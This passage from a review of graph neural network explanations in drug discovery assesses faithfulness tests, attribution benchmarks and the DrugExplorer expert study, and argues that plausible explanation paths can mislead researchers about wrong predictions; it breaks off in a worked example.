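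Some of the fall to 0.628 may reflect damage to the graph rather than lost evidence, although GraphMask reduces this problem by replacing the dropped messages with substitutes. A more practical limitation is that the test used all the high-scoring links, while a user sees only the few that form a path, so 0.886 doesn't show how well TxGNN would predict from those few.

It also does not show whether any one prediction is true. Suppose TxGNN gives a useless drug a score of 0.95. If the explanation is faithful, the links it keeps will also produce a score of about 0.95, so the explanation will pass the test even though the prediction is wrong. The figure is also an average over many drug–disease pairs, so the kept links could raise some scores and lower others with little effect on the average. To know whether the explanation for a particular drug is faithful, someone has to compare that drug's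 score with and without the other links.

In the stability test, TxGNN's importance scores changed less than those from GNNExplainer and two other methods. Stability is desirable, but on its own it is a weak test of an explanation, because software that highlighted the same few well-connected genes for every disease would be perfectly stable.

### Good predictions from the wrong atoms

Shortcut learning happens when a model predicts well from a pattern that holds in its data but is not the real reason for the answer. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a drug-repurposing model that has learned that an antidepressant treats major depression can easily suggest it for obsessive–compulsive disorder, and will look accurate in tests full of such pairs. But the model may not be useful for a disease with no known treatment.

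In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018), McCloskey and colleagues looked for shortcuts in models of molecules. They invented the labels, calling a molecule "binding" if it contained certain combinations of chemical groups, so they knew exactly which atoms should matter. Two kinds of graph neural network learned to predict the labels. On new molecules, both had an AUC close to 1.0, meaning they almost always ranked a binding molecule above a non-binding one.

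The researchers then scored the atoms with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up how the prediction responds as a molecule's features change from a blank starting point to their real values. For several rules, the scores matched the right atoms much less well than the models' accuracy would suggest, and the match got worse as the rules involved more groups.

A poor match could come from the attribution method or from the model. McCloskey and colleagues examined molecules that the models had classified correctly but for which the explanations were poor, and traced the problem to biases in the data. If nearly every molecule with the required group also has a certain ring, a model can use the ring and still score close to 1.0, because the test molecules come from the same collection. The model will fail when a chemist designs a molecule that has the ring without the group.

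*Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020) found a similar gap in simpler models, which represent a molecule by a list of the fragments it contains. The researchers then used the wrongly highlighted atoms to help them build molecules by hand that exposed the models' weaknesses. These explanations were useful because they looked wrong to anyone who knew the rule. In a real drug project nobody knows the rule, so a chemist can't always tell whether an unexpected highlight is a model's mistake or a discovery.

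When a benchmark uses real compounds, its designers have to infer which atoms should matter. In *Explaining compound activity predictions with a substructure-aware loss for graph neural networks*, Amara, Rodríguez-Pérez and Jiménez-Luna (2023) used pairs of compounds that share at least half their structure but differ at least tenfold in potency. They assumed that the atoms the two compounds don't share cause the difference, so a good explanation should give those atoms a higher average score in the more potent compound.

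Across 350 protein targets, graph neural networks did worse on this test than random forests, an older method that averages the output of many decision trees. This was true for all five attribution methods applied to the networks. Yet both kinds of model predicted potency about equally well, with an average correlation of 0.96 with the measured values, weighted by test set size. Comparing their accuracy would not have revealed that their explanations differed in quality.

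Amara and colleagues then changed the training so that a network had to account for the difference in potency using only the atoms that differed. Explanations improved for 60% to 66% of the targets, depending on the attribution method, but were still worse than the random forests'. The simple average correlation between predicted and measured potency fell from 0.89 to 0.84.

One of their examples is a compound that binds to factor Xa, a protein involved in blood clotting. According to the benchmark, one part of the compound strengthened its effect. The ordinary network gave that part an average score of −0.27, as if it weakened the effect, while the retrained network gave it +0.39. A chemist who believed the first score might have removed a part that made the compound more potent.

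The benchmark tests whether an explanation agrees with chemistry, but not whether it reflects how the model made its prediction. If the ordinary network did treat that part of the compound as harmful, then −0.27 accurately described what the network did, even though the network was mistaken.

### Atoms that touch the protein

Some attributions do recover atoms that matter. In *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs’ Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions*, Mahindran, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied four attribution methods to networks that predict how strongly compounds bind to kinases, which are common targets of cancer drugs, and to G-protein-coupled receptors, which pass signals into cells. The networks processed the compound and the protein separately and had no information about how the two fit together. The researchers could therefore check the highlighted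 atoms against laboratory measurements of 759 kinase complexes and 161 receptor complexes.

They counted an atom as highlighted only if all four methods placed it in the top half of the compound's atoms. The table shows how many of the atoms near the protein met that standard. Distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre.

| Distance from the protein | Highlighted, kinases | Highlighted, receptors |
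|---|---|---|
| Within 2 Å | 76% | 33% |
| Within 3 Å | 15% | 15% |
| Within 4 Å | 13% | 11% |

The result at 2 Å is encouraging, especially for kinases. In the drug bosentan, all seven highlighted atoms touch the receptor. The networks had no data on where the contacts were, so they seem to have learned something about which parts of a compound matter for binding.

However, the finding is narrower than it appears from the 76%. Mahindran and colleagues describe 4 Å as the usual limit for direct contact, and the methods highlighted only 13% of the atoms within that distance. That may be no better than chance, because the atoms that all four methods chose were, on average, about 15% of those that any of them chose, and so at most about 15% of all the atoms in a typical compound. The positive result therefore depends on the atoms within 2 Å, which, by the paper's percentages, are at most about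 a sixth of the kinase compounds' atoms within 4 Å.

The highlighted atoms also tended to be near the outside of the compound, where atoms are more likely to touch a protein anyway. Comparing them with other outer atoms would show how much of the effect remains.

If four methods each chose half the atoms at random, their overlap would be about 7%, so 15% is better than chance. But chemists who use different methods on the same network would still often see different atoms highlighted. For each method's top 10% of atoms, the overlap was only 1.4%.

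It is also unclear whether the networks learned about binding or partly memorized compounds from training. For kinases, the best network's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured values when the test included compounds and proteins it had already seen in other combinations. The correlation fell to 0.64 for new compounds and 0.49 for compounds with a new core structure. The size of this drop suggests that having seen the compounds in training helped, although new compounds are harder to predict anyway. Mahindran and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their model in the setting where the most information leaks from the training data into the test.

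A network that recognised a familiar compound could still highlight atoms that touch the protein, because those atoms may also distinguish the compound from others. This would be easier to check in a network whose input also includes links between the compound's atoms and nearby parts of the protein, such as GEMS, the graph neural network described in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*. An explanation of such a model could show whether a prediction depends on those links or mostly on the compound itself.

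### Explanations that change with the data

An explanation describes how a model responds to one version of a graph, and that version may contain errors. Jiang, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying uncertainty in graph neural network explanations*, point out that missing links, noisy measurements and uncertainty about the model's learned weights can change an explanation even if the prediction stays the same. Most explanation methods don't account for these uncertainties and show a single result, which can make users overconfident.

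Their remedy is to recalculate the explanation many times on altered versions of the graph. If a link receives the scores *S*₁ to *S*ₙ, with an average of *m*, its uncertainty is the variance

Σ(*S*ᵢ − *m*)² / (*n* − 1).

Suppose a link has an average score of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, the link passes a threshold of 0.5 in about 60% of the versions. If the scores also vary independently, a path that needs four such links would be complete in only about 13% of them. A user who sees only one version sees either a complete path or none, and cannot tell how easily the result could have been different.

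Stable and faithful explanations can still point to a coincidence in the data. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) propose a test for this in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They train a new network to concentrate on the parts of a graph that an explanation method selects, then test it on graphs that differ from the training data, such as heavier molecules. The selected parts should still predict the property well if they cause it, but less well if they only happened to accompany it in the training data.

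The researchers tried this on 4,592 molecules from a dataset about mutations. When they guided one type of network with parts that experts had marked, its accuracy on molecules of different weights was 2.7% to 10.4% higher than that of a network without guidance. Most of the eight explanation methods also helped, but much less. Input × Gradient, one of the four methods in the binding study, made accuracy worse in two of the four comparisons.

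These gains are probably overstated, because Zhang and colleagues report the best result from several test sets in each comparison. A low score could also mean either that the explanation method misrepresented the original network or that it accurately described a network that had learned a coincidental pattern.

### Why there is usually a path

In a knowledge graph, a misleading explanation can consist entirely of true facts. TxGNN's graph has at least 65 links per node on average, so the number of routes grows quickly with each step. If a drug has *d*₁ links, a disease has *d*₂, the average node has *k* and the graph has *N* nodes, then a rough estimate of the number of four-link routes between the drug and the disease is

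*d*₁ × *d*₂ × *k*² / *N*.

A drug with *d*₁ links leads to about *d*₁*k* places in two steps, and a disease with *d*₂ links leads to about *d*₂*k*. Any two of these places have a 1 in *N* chance of being the same, so about *d*₁*d*₂*k*²/*N* four-link routes connect the drug to the disease. With *k* = 65 and *N* = 123,527, an obscure drug and an obscure disease with five links each have about one route between them, while a well-studied pair with 300 links each has about 3,000. Even if the explanation software kept 14.9% of the links at random, one or two of those 3,000 routes would probably remain intact.

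These numbers are only illustrative, because neither real links nor the ones GraphMask keeps are random. Some nodes also have far more links than others, which creates many extra routes through them. But the estimate shows why a path between a famous drug and a common disease is not surprising.

The number of links an item has also reflects how much researchers have studied it. A gene that hundreds of laboratories study collects hundreds of recorded links, while another may have few because nobody has looked for them. Allemailem and colleagues warn that a faithful explanation can still emphasise well-connected or heavily studied items instead of a mechanism specific to the disease. Greater faithfulness would not solve this, because if the model itself favours well-studied drugs, a faithful path will run through well-studied genes. Experts may then find the path more plausible because they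 recognise the names. Huang and colleagues accept that biased and outdated information in medical knowledge graphs is a problem for TxGNN.

### Zolpidem for Kleefstra syndrome

One of the three cases that Huang and colleagues use to show that TxGNN's explanations fit medical evidence concerns Kleefstra syndrome. This rare condition results from mutations in the gene EHMT1 and causes intellectual disability, delayed speech and often autism. TxGNN's top candidate was zolpidem, a sleeping pill, with a score of 0.917. It gave two paths:

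- Kleefstra syndrome → EHMT1 → prefrontal cortex → GABRA1 → zolpidem
- Kleefstra syndrome → intellectual disability → autism susceptibility 1 → GABRA1 → zolpidem

GABRA1 is the gene for one part of the receptor on which zolpidem acts. (The paper's text names GABRG2, the gene for another part of the same receptor, but its diagram says GABRA1.)

Huang and colleagues cite reports that zolpidem, a sedative, has the opposite effect in some people with severe brain injuries or neurodevelopmental disorders, temporarily improving their speech, movement and alertness. Without this effect, a sedative would seem a strange choice for children whose brains are already underactive. The paper describes the support as anecdotal evidence and some clinical studies, and mentions no trial in people with Kleefstra syndrome. The model had not seen the reported cases in training, so they give its prediction some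 independent support.

They give the paths much less support, because the paths don't contain the paradoxical effect that makes zolpidem interesting. The first path shows that EHMT1 and GABRA1 are both active in the prefrontal cortex, as are a great many other genes. The second relies on intellectual disability, which many conditions cause. Like the amyl nitrite path, neither shows whether zolpidem would help or harm. Flumazenil reverses zolpidem's effects by blocking the site where zolpidem acts, yet it would have the same two paths if the knowledge graph links it to GABRA1.

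Huang and colleagues also looked for medical evidence after they knew which drug TxGNN had chosen. A determined search might find encouraging evidence about many well-studied drugs that act on the brain.

Before treating the paths as support, researchers would need to know how often wrong candidates get equally good paths. They could take drugs that TxGNN ranks low for Kleefstra syndrome and drugs that have failed in similar conditions, and match them to zolpidem by their number of links. The comparison should include drugs with the opposite effect on the same receptor. The software would find the best path for each drug at the same threshold, and specialists would rate the paths and search the literature without knowing which drug TxGNN had recommended.

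The value of a path as evidence depends on how many times more common such paths are among drugs that work than among drugs that don't. Suppose a candidate has a 2% chance of working before anyone looks at its path, and 90% of drugs that work have a path this convincing. If 75% of drugs that don't work also have one, seeing the path raises the candidate's chance only to about 2.4%. If just 5% of them do, the chance rises to about 27%. Huang and colleagues' account of zolpidem doesn't include the rate for drugs that don't work, so readers can't tell from it which case is closer to the truth.

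## How have experts responded to graph explanations in drug discovery and diagnosis?

A convincing path for a useless drug does harm only if experts act on it. In *Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) asked medical professionals to judge a graph model's predictions with and without explanatory paths. The TxGNN paper by Huang and colleagues reports part of the same experiment as evidence for TxGNN's explanations. The participants, number of predictions and results match, so the two papers count as one study of 12 people.

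### Why the researchers chose paths

Wang and colleagues built DrugExplorer, a tool for biologists, physicians and pharmacologists, who may get a long list of candidate drugs from a model but can test only a few. They started from how an expert would explain why a drug works. For example, ibuprofen relieves pain because it inhibits COX, an enzyme the body needs to make prostaglandins, which play an important part in pain. A path in a graph from ibuprofen through COX and a biological pathway to pain follows much the same steps as that explanation.

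They expected paths to work better than two other displays. A node display shows the important neighbours of the drug and of the disease without connecting the two. A subgraph display shows the important links as a web, and the user has to find any connection between the drug and the disease.

This is a sensible way to design a readable display, but it makes an explanation plausible even when the prediction is wrong. As with TxGNN, separate software finds the paths after the model makes its prediction. An expert who sees a familiar kind of argument may still assume that the model used it to make the prediction.

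DrugExplorer also groups paths of the same type, such as disease → protein → drug, and lets users hide a group they find unconvincing. This reduces clutter, but it can make the remaining explanation look stronger than the one the software produced. Wang and colleagues plan to use these choices to train the model. That could improve its predictions, but it could also lead the model to produce paths that experts find convincing for drugs that don't work.

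### The experiment

The participants were five practising physicians, five clinical researchers and two medical students who had worked as pharmacists. All had worked in medicine-related fields for more than five years, and none knew the project. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts, Slack channels and email lists.

After a ten-minute tutorial, each participant judged 16 predictions that a drug could treat a disease, 12 of them right and four wrong. Each person saw four predictions with paths, four with a subgraph, four with nodes and four with only the model's confidence score. GraphMask produced all three kinds of explanation, so the experiment compared ways of displaying links rather than ways of choosing them. Participants said whether the drug could treat the disease and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

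| Display | Correct answers | Average confidence | Average time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 54.2% | 2.38 | 18 seconds |
| Nodes | 54.2% | 2.69 | 93 seconds |
| Subgraph | 66.7% | 3.17 | 92 seconds |
| Paths | 79.2% | 3.54 | 58 seconds |

Participants were significantly more accurate (P = 0.044) and more confident (P = 0.004) with paths than with the score alone. Nodes and subgraphs did not significantly improve accuracy or confidence over the score. Huang and colleagues report a 46% gain in accuracy from paths, which is relative to the 54.2% that participants reached with the score. The absolute gain is 25 percentage points.

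Participants needed about half a minute less with paths than with the other two explanations, and their answers were no worse. The highlighted line in the maze experiment had a similar advantage over written directions.

Experts still took three times as long with paths as with the score alone. Wang and colleagues write that paths did better than the score on all three measures, but that can't be true of time. The extra 40 seconds per candidate matters little before an expensive laboratory experiment, but it adds more than an hour for every hundred candidates.

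Huang and colleagues report results from 192 trials, from 12 people with 16 predictions each. Each of the four displays had 48 trials, so the comparison between paths and the score uses only 96. Those 96 trials come from just 12 people and 16 drug–disease pairs, so a pair that happened to be easy would count several times. Because the P value is so close to the usual cutoff of 0.05, a repeat of the experiment with other pairs might well find no significant difference.

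### Right and wrong predictions

Neither paper's main text gives participants' results on the wrong predictions. The totals still support some conclusions if the wrong predictions were spread evenly across the displays, which is likely, because the researchers balanced the order across participants. In that case, each display had 36 right predictions and 12 wrong ones, so the always-accept benchmark was 75%.

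With only the score, participants gave 26 correct answers, ten fewer than the benchmark and two more than expected from tossing a coin. They must have rejected at least ten of the 36 correct predictions, an under-reliance rate of at least 28%, so they could have improved a lot simply by accepting more predictions.

With paths, they gave 38 correct answers, two more than the benchmark of accepting every prediction. A rough 95% confidence interval for their accuracy is 66% to 88%, so the experiment doesn't show that they did better than that benchmark. If the path display had by chance included ten wrong predictions instead of 12, accepting every prediction would also have given 38 correct answers.

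Those 38 correct answers are consistent with over-reliance rates from 0% to 83%. The rate would be 83% if participants accepted all 36 right predictions and ten of the 12 wrong ones, and 0% if they rejected every wrong prediction and accepted only 26 of the right ones. The table gives two less extreme possibilities, both constructed to match the published totals.

| | Paths expose errors: score only | Paths expose errors: with paths | Paths persuade: score only | Paths persuade: with paths |
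|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 36) | 22 | 28 | 18 | 35 |
| Wrong predictions accepted (of 12) | 8 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Over-reliance rate | 67% | 17% | 33% | 75% |
| Correct answers (of 48) | 26 | 38 | 26 | 38 |

Accuracy rises by the same amount in both cases. In the first, paths make experts much better at catching the model's mistakes, but in the second, experts accept more than twice as many mistakes as before.

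One more number would settle the matter. To reach 38 correct answers, participants must have accepted 26 more right predictions than wrong ones. If they accepted *T* predictions in total with paths, the number of wrong ones among them is

(*T* − 26) / 2.

A total of 30 would mean two wrong acceptances, and a total of 44 would mean nine.

At least some of the gain almost certainly came from participants accepting more right predictions. Given the totals, the whole gain could have come from rejecting wrong predictions only if participants had accepted all 12 of them with the score alone and none with paths.

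Whether that is good news depends on how often the model is right. In the experiment, three quarters of its predictions were correct, a much higher share than on a real list of candidates. Wang and colleagues report that their model ranked 79.5% of the correct drug–disease pairs in the top 5%, but the top 5% of more than 7,000 drugs is at least 350 candidates for each disease, and most of them won't work. Suppose that 5% of the candidates on a real list work, and that experts accept right and wrong predictions at the rates in the table. Paths would then raise experts' accuracy from 35% to 83% if they help experts spot errors, but lower it from 66% to 29% if they make experts more likely to accept any prediction, because nearly all the extra acceptances would be mistakes.

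Huang and colleagues report that participants were more confident in the model's correct predictions when they saw paths (P < 0.01). The main text gives no matching figure for incorrect predictions. If confidence rose just as much for those, a research team couldn't use their confidence to decide which candidates to drop.

### Blind trust and unfamiliar drugs

According to Huang and colleagues, paths helped experts examine predicted drugs and "identify failure points" more effectively than other displays did. If a failure point means a wrong prediction, the published results don't test this claim. Paths were not significantly more accurate than subgraphs, so their claimed advantage over other displays holds only against nodes.

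Wang and colleagues write that they saw none of the blind trust reported in some earlier studies, and suggest that people in medicine are more careful because their decisions are critical. Their evidence is largely what participants told them. All 12 said they first checked a prediction against their own knowledge, and nine said they usually looked at the explanation even when they already knew enough to decide. These accounts are believable, but people's reports of their own reliance are only a rough guide to what they do. Participants also shared their screens with an interviewer during the experiment, which would make most people more careful than usual.

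When participants didn't know the drug or disease, they said they instead checked whether the explanation looked relevant to the field. Five of them called a path of the form disease → protein → drug strong evidence, because the drug acts on a protein directly associated with the disease. A clinical researcher was less impressed by paths that run through a part of the body, calling them "more like a correlation rather than a causation".

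These are reasonable rules of thumb. The second would count against TxGNN's first path for zolpidem, which ran through the prefrontal cortex. But a harmful drug can pass the first rule, because drugs with opposite effects on a protein can have the same path, as zolpidem and flumazenil might.

An expert who knows the drugs would spot the problem at once, but someone who doesn't can judge only by the path. Models like TxGNN are meant for such situations, since 92% of the diseases TxGNN covers have no approved drug. Wang and colleagues credit the participants' own knowledge with preventing blind trust, but that knowledge would protect them least in these situations. An experiment could measure this by asking experts beforehand which drugs and diseases they know, then comparing how often they over-rely on the model for familiar and unfamiliar pairs.

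### What experts read into an explanation

All the participants said they judged predictions mainly by looking for a connection between the drug and the disease. The node display doesn't show one. Two people searched for neighbours that the drug and disease shared, which one of them found "extremely painful". Others treated the nodes as background. A pain specialist looked at the symptoms and pathways near the drug and used prior knowledge to judge whether they were relevant to the disease.

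Wang and colleagues suggest that when an explanation doesn't suit experts, they add information until it resembles their own reasoning. This can be useful because it brings in knowledge the model lacks, but an expert may also be persuaded by an argument she supplied herself. Participants' low confidence with the node display suggests that they noticed how much they were filling in. A path leaves smaller gaps, which may be harder to notice. For example, if it doesn't show whether a drug activates or blocks a protein, a reader may assume the helpful effect.

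Three participants said that the difference between the explanations and real biological mechanisms was sometimes confusing. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a thick line meant that a link was important to the prediction, but users could easily think it meant that the biological relationship was strong. This confusion is serious because the model may rely heavily on a link with poor evidence. The thick line should then make an expert more doubtful, but it would reassure someone who misread it.

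Five participants wanted more information about the items and links. The same clinical researcher said that a path through a shared biological pathway could be strong evidence, but only with details of how the protein takes part in that pathway. DrugExplorer couldn't supply such details because the model used only the type of each link, such as "drug targets protein".

### The Alzheimer's example

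Ten of the participants also took part in an interview, which began with a demonstration of the model's suggestions for Alzheimer's disease. One group of candidates consisted of drugs for type 2 diabetes, including repaglinide. DrugExplorer showed two kinds of path for it. The shorter one ran through PPARG, a protein that repaglinide targets and that is associated with Alzheimer's disease. The longer one was

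repaglinide → CYP2C8 → ibuprofen → BCL2 → Alzheimer's disease.

Wang and colleagues take the longer path to mean that repaglinide shares a target with ibuprofen, which can delay some forms of Alzheimer's pathology. The study they cite for ibuprofen's effect used mice. A bigger problem is that the shared target, CYP2C8, is a liver enzyme that helps break down many drugs. Two drugs that share it may leave the body in a similar way, but a pharmacologist can infer very little from this about what repaglinide does in the brain. Every link in the path can be true, but a user who doesn't recognise CYP2C8 can't tell from the path that it is a poor reason to test the drug.

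The model also suggested drugs used for Parkinson's disease, such as orphenadrine, although some research indicates that people with Alzheimer's disease shouldn't take them. These drugs had only longer paths, not a short one through a single protein, so the participants' rule of thumb would have given them some reason to doubt the predictions. Wang and colleagues say this case shows how their tool's explanations help people identify predictions that may be inaccurate. It would be better evidence if experts who didn't know about that research had seen the paths and rejected the drugs.

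They also argue that even the prediction of a harmful drug shows that the model can find associations missing from its training data. That may be true, but it's of little use to someone who needs to know whether the drug helps.

Some newer tools add text to the paths. *molIEreVIS*, a paper on exploring the evidence behind drug-repurposing predictions, describes one called HypoChainer, which lets experts ask a language model why a graph model suggested a drug. The answers draw on links that exist in the knowledge graph, which should reduce invented facts. This wouldn't help with repaglinide, where the links exist but the problem is what they mean. Fluent text could even make the longer path more persuasive, as written explanations did for some readers of chest X-rays.

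### Preference and reliance

Huang and colleagues report that 11 of the 12 participants agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable, while eight disagreed with relying on the predictions without explanations. In the interviews, participants were enthusiastic but stressed that clinical trials would still be essential.

Questionnaire answers don't show what people do with a wrong prediction. Kayser's participants, for example, preferred the written explanations, which led them to accept more mistakes. Participants also give one overall opinion of a tool that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If they don't know which predictions were wrong, they can't judge how well the explanations revealed the errors.

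Preferences can also change quickly. During the tutorial, one clinical researcher thought that the subgraph was "so much better than others". After judging the 16 predictions, the same person said that paths gave all the information needed in a simpler form, and that the subgraph was just nicer to look at. Two other participants changed their minds about the displays. Wang and colleagues conclude that experts may give inaccurate feedback if they haven't used an explanation for a real task. The same caution applies to any survey that asks chemists whether they find a coloured molecule helpful.

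The pain specialist, who often prescribed drugs off-label (for uses that regulators haven't approved), described a plan for using the tool:

1. Pick candidates whose explanations make biomedical sense.
2. Check the mechanism and make sure that the drug has no adverse effect.
3. Prescribe it to some patients who haven't responded to standard treatments.
4. Run clinical trials if it seems to work.

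The second step is a safeguard if the check uses evidence from outside the knowledge graph. But only drugs with an appealing path get that far, and patients would take them before any trial. Repurposed drugs are already on the market, so a doctor who accepts a wrong prediction can act on it much sooner than with a new compound. In a laboratory, the same mistake would waste time and money.

### What doctors had already prescribed

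Huang and colleagues also compared TxGNN's predictions with the prescription records of 1.27 million adults in a New York health system. For each of 478 diseases, they calculated the log odds ratio between the diagnosis and each drug, which is higher when patients with the disease receive the drug more often than expected. The average was 2.26 for TxGNN's top new candidate, about 1.09 for candidates in the bottom half of its rankings and 2.92 for approved treatments.

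The doctors who wrote these prescriptions hadn't seen TxGNN's predictions or paths, so their choices are useful independent evidence about the predictions, but not about whether the explanations help. The evidence is also indirect, because people with one disease often have another, and a doctor may have prescribed the drug for that one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such confounding factors could have affected the results.

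In Huang and colleagues' own example, TxGNN's top candidate for Wilson's disease, which causes copper to build up in the body, was deferasirox. The records showed a very strong association between the two (5.26). As further support, Huang and colleagues cite literature indicating that deferasirox may effectively remove iron from the liver. Deferasirox might still help people with Wilson's disease, but that evidence is about iron, not copper. A busy expert could easily miss the difference, because a drug that clears metal from the liver sounds so relevant.

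### Diagnosis

In diagnosis, an expert can compare a graph explanation with a patient or a tissue sample. Some models help find the cause of a rare disease by linking a patient's symptoms to genes through a knowledge graph. If the explanation is a path from seizures to a gene, a geneticist can check whether the patient has seizures and a harmful mutation in that gene. Other models turn an image of tissue into a graph whose nodes are cells, and a pathologist can look at the cells that the explanation highlights. For a drug that nobody has tried against a disease, an experiment may be the only comparable check.

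Wrong graph explanations could be easier to catch in diagnosis than in drug discovery, but DrugExplorer's participants judged only treatments, so their results can't confirm this. The model may also highlight cells that are abnormal yet still put the sample in the wrong category, and several genes can have good paths to the same symptoms. If researchers only ask pathologists whether the highlighted cells look relevant, they learn whether the explanation is plausible, not whether pathologists rely on wrong diagnoses.

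## How far do the clinical findings carry over to graph explanations?

The DrugExplorer experiment doesn't show how many wrong predictions experts accept when they see a path. Studies of clinicians do address this, and most found that explanations gave little protection against wrong advice. But those clinicians were reading images or treating patients, so applying their results to people who pick drugs for testing is an inference. Its strength depends on how similar the two jobs are.

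| | Clinician with a patient | Researcher choosing candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Time per prediction | About 35 to 85 seconds in two experiments | About a minute in one experiment, but days if a candidate deserves it |
| Ways to check | Examine the patient, open the record, order a test | Search the literature, run laboratory tests, eventually run a trial |
| Share of predictions that are right | Often high, but very low for some alerts | Usually low |
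| Delay before feedback | Hours to years | Days to years |
| Who bears the harm of accepting a wrong prediction | The patient | The research budget, unless a doctor prescribes the drug |

### Comparing the conditions

Researchers appear to have more time than clinicians to assess a prediction, but they may not use it. The experts in the DrugExplorer experiment spent an average of 58 seconds on a prediction with paths, similar to the time clinicians spend on an X-ray or a risk score. This was a study session rather than normal laboratory work, but reviewing 350 candidates at ten minutes each would take 58 hours, so researchers probably often make the first selection quickly. Extra time also helps only if they spend it on outside evidence rather than on the path itself.

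Checking costs far more in drug discovery. *The Role of Explainable AI in Knowledge Graph-Based Drug Repurposing* (Mustafa, Awadallah and colleagues, 2025) puts the average cost of bringing a drug to market at about $374 million, or as much as $1.3 billion counting failures. Wang and colleagues give $2 billion to $3 billion for a new drug and suggest that repurposing an existing one could cost a quarter of that. Both papers took their figures from elsewhere, and the figures differ widely, but at any of these costs nobody can fully check every candidate. The maze experiments showed that people accept more wrong suggestions when checking takes more effort. This suggests that researchers will rely on explanations when they decide what to test. The drugs they choose then go through tests anyway, whereas a doctor who accepts a diagnosis may never look further.

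The largest difference between medicine and drug discovery is probably how often predictions are right. In traditional drug development, about 90% of candidate molecules fail before or during the first phase of human trials (Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan, 2026, in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*). The failure rate for a model's list of candidates could be higher or lower. If automation bias grows with a system's accuracy, people who expect most candidates to fail should be warier of the model's predictions. This is also an inference, and medical models can be wrong often too, as the Epic Sepsis Model's many false alerts show.

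Accepting a prediction also means something different in drug discovery. A physician who accepts a diagnosis treats it as true, but a researcher who accepts a drug candidate judges only that it is worth testing, which may be sensible even with a one-in-ten chance of success. The drug's failure alone therefore doesn't mean she made a mistake. The explanation has misled her if it made her choose worse candidates than she would have chosen without it.

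The evidence on feedback is limited. Immediate feedback may have led some of Bansal's participants to ignore a model that made obvious mistakes. A chemist with a test that gives results in days could learn the same way, probably faster than a radiologist who hears about a missed cancer two years later. But someone looking for an Alzheimer's drug could choose hundreds of candidates before seeing the first trial results.

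People in the maze experiments accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they had more money at stake. Researchers might therefore be less careful than clinicians, because they risk only a failed laboratory test rather than harm to a patient. But researchers pay for their mistakes out of their own budgets and clinicians don't, so the difference in stakes could make researchers either more or less careful.

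### Why experts may respond in the same way

The conditions support different answers. A stronger argument for transfer is that when experts in either field can't verify a prediction, they ask whether its explanation makes sense instead. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) treats this as one of the purposes of an explanation in the clinic, where users are supposed to find errors by judging how well the explanation agrees with what they know. DrugExplorer's participants described doing much the same with unfamiliar drugs.

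Developers such as Mustafa and colleagues recommend explanations because they let researchers check whether a suggestion is biologically plausible. In *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025), chemistry experts compared highlighted molecules from a new method, seven existing methods and two random controls. The new method's highlights came closest to the experts' intuition about which atoms make a compound soluble. This comparison tested only plausibility, though the random controls make it a better test of that than most.

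*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct. Clinicians and drug researchers who judge a prediction by whether its explanation is convincing can therefore accept a wrong one. The evidence that both groups judge predictions this way comes mostly from experts' descriptions of themselves. The claim that this misleads drug researchers as often as written explanations misled readers of chest X-rays is an inference.

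Explanations have also failed to help outside clinics. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. About half of the studies provided explanations, which did not significantly improve the decisions. Because this result holds across so many tasks, it is less likely to depend on the pressures of hospital work, though drug discovery might be an exception.

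The argument against transfer is that a chemist can test the model's prediction. Kayser's participants had only an image and an explanation to go on, but a chemist can add the compound to a dish of bacteria and see whether they grow, and the result doesn't depend on how convincing the highlighted atoms were.

### A class of antibiotics

*‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (Wong and Collins, 2023) summarises how researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used explanations in this way to find new antibiotics. The team first tested 39,312 compounds to see which stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, and which killed three types of human cell. They trained graph neural networks on the results and used the networks to score 12,076,365 other compounds. They kept 3,646 with high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity, suitable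 chemical properties and a structure unlike known antibiotics.

The team then computed explanations for 380 of these compounds. Their software repeatedly removed atoms and bonds from a molecule and scored what was left, to find a small piece, called a rationale, that accounted for a large part of the prediction. After laboratory tests, the team focused on a rationale that two compounds shared. Both compounds worked against bacteria that resist several existing drugs, including MRSA, a resistant form of *S. aureus*, and one reduced MRSA infections in two mouse models.

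A rationale was useful here because it had implications for more than one molecule. If the piece is responsible for the activity, other compounds containing it should tend to work too, and a laboratory can test them. Two active compounds with the same piece provide some support for this. A stricter test would alter the piece and see whether the activity disappeared. *MPGE* (2026), which presents a newer explanation method for molecules, likewise distinguishes evidence that an explanation is faithful to a model from validated chemical knowledge. Allemailem and colleagues add that an explanation can improve the design of the next experiment but cannot replace the experiment.

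The study is good evidence that researchers can use graph explanations as hypotheses, but much weaker evidence that the explanations help people choose compounds. Scores and filters had cut 12 million compounds to 3,646 before the team computed any rationales. Wong and Collins report that the approach substantially raised the rate of true discoveries, but that gain came from the whole system. Lynn Silver, a consultant who commented on the study, thought the approach might improve the odds compared with random screening. To measure what the rationales contributed, the team would have to compare choices made with them to choices based on the same scores alone.

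The team's predictions were also unusually easy to check. They could run their growth test on tens of thousands of compounds before they had a model, which no one can do with a treatment for dementia. Successes are also easier to find in journals than failures, so one good rationale doesn't show how many others failed. Sardar, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, warn that researchers who use AI to design antimicrobial molecules rarely publish inactive candidates, which makes the methods look more successful than they are.

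### When an explanation is evidence

Suppose a model proposes 200 candidates, of which 20 are active. The explanation is plausible for 80% of the active candidates and 60% of the inactive ones.

| | Plausible explanation | Implausible explanation | All |
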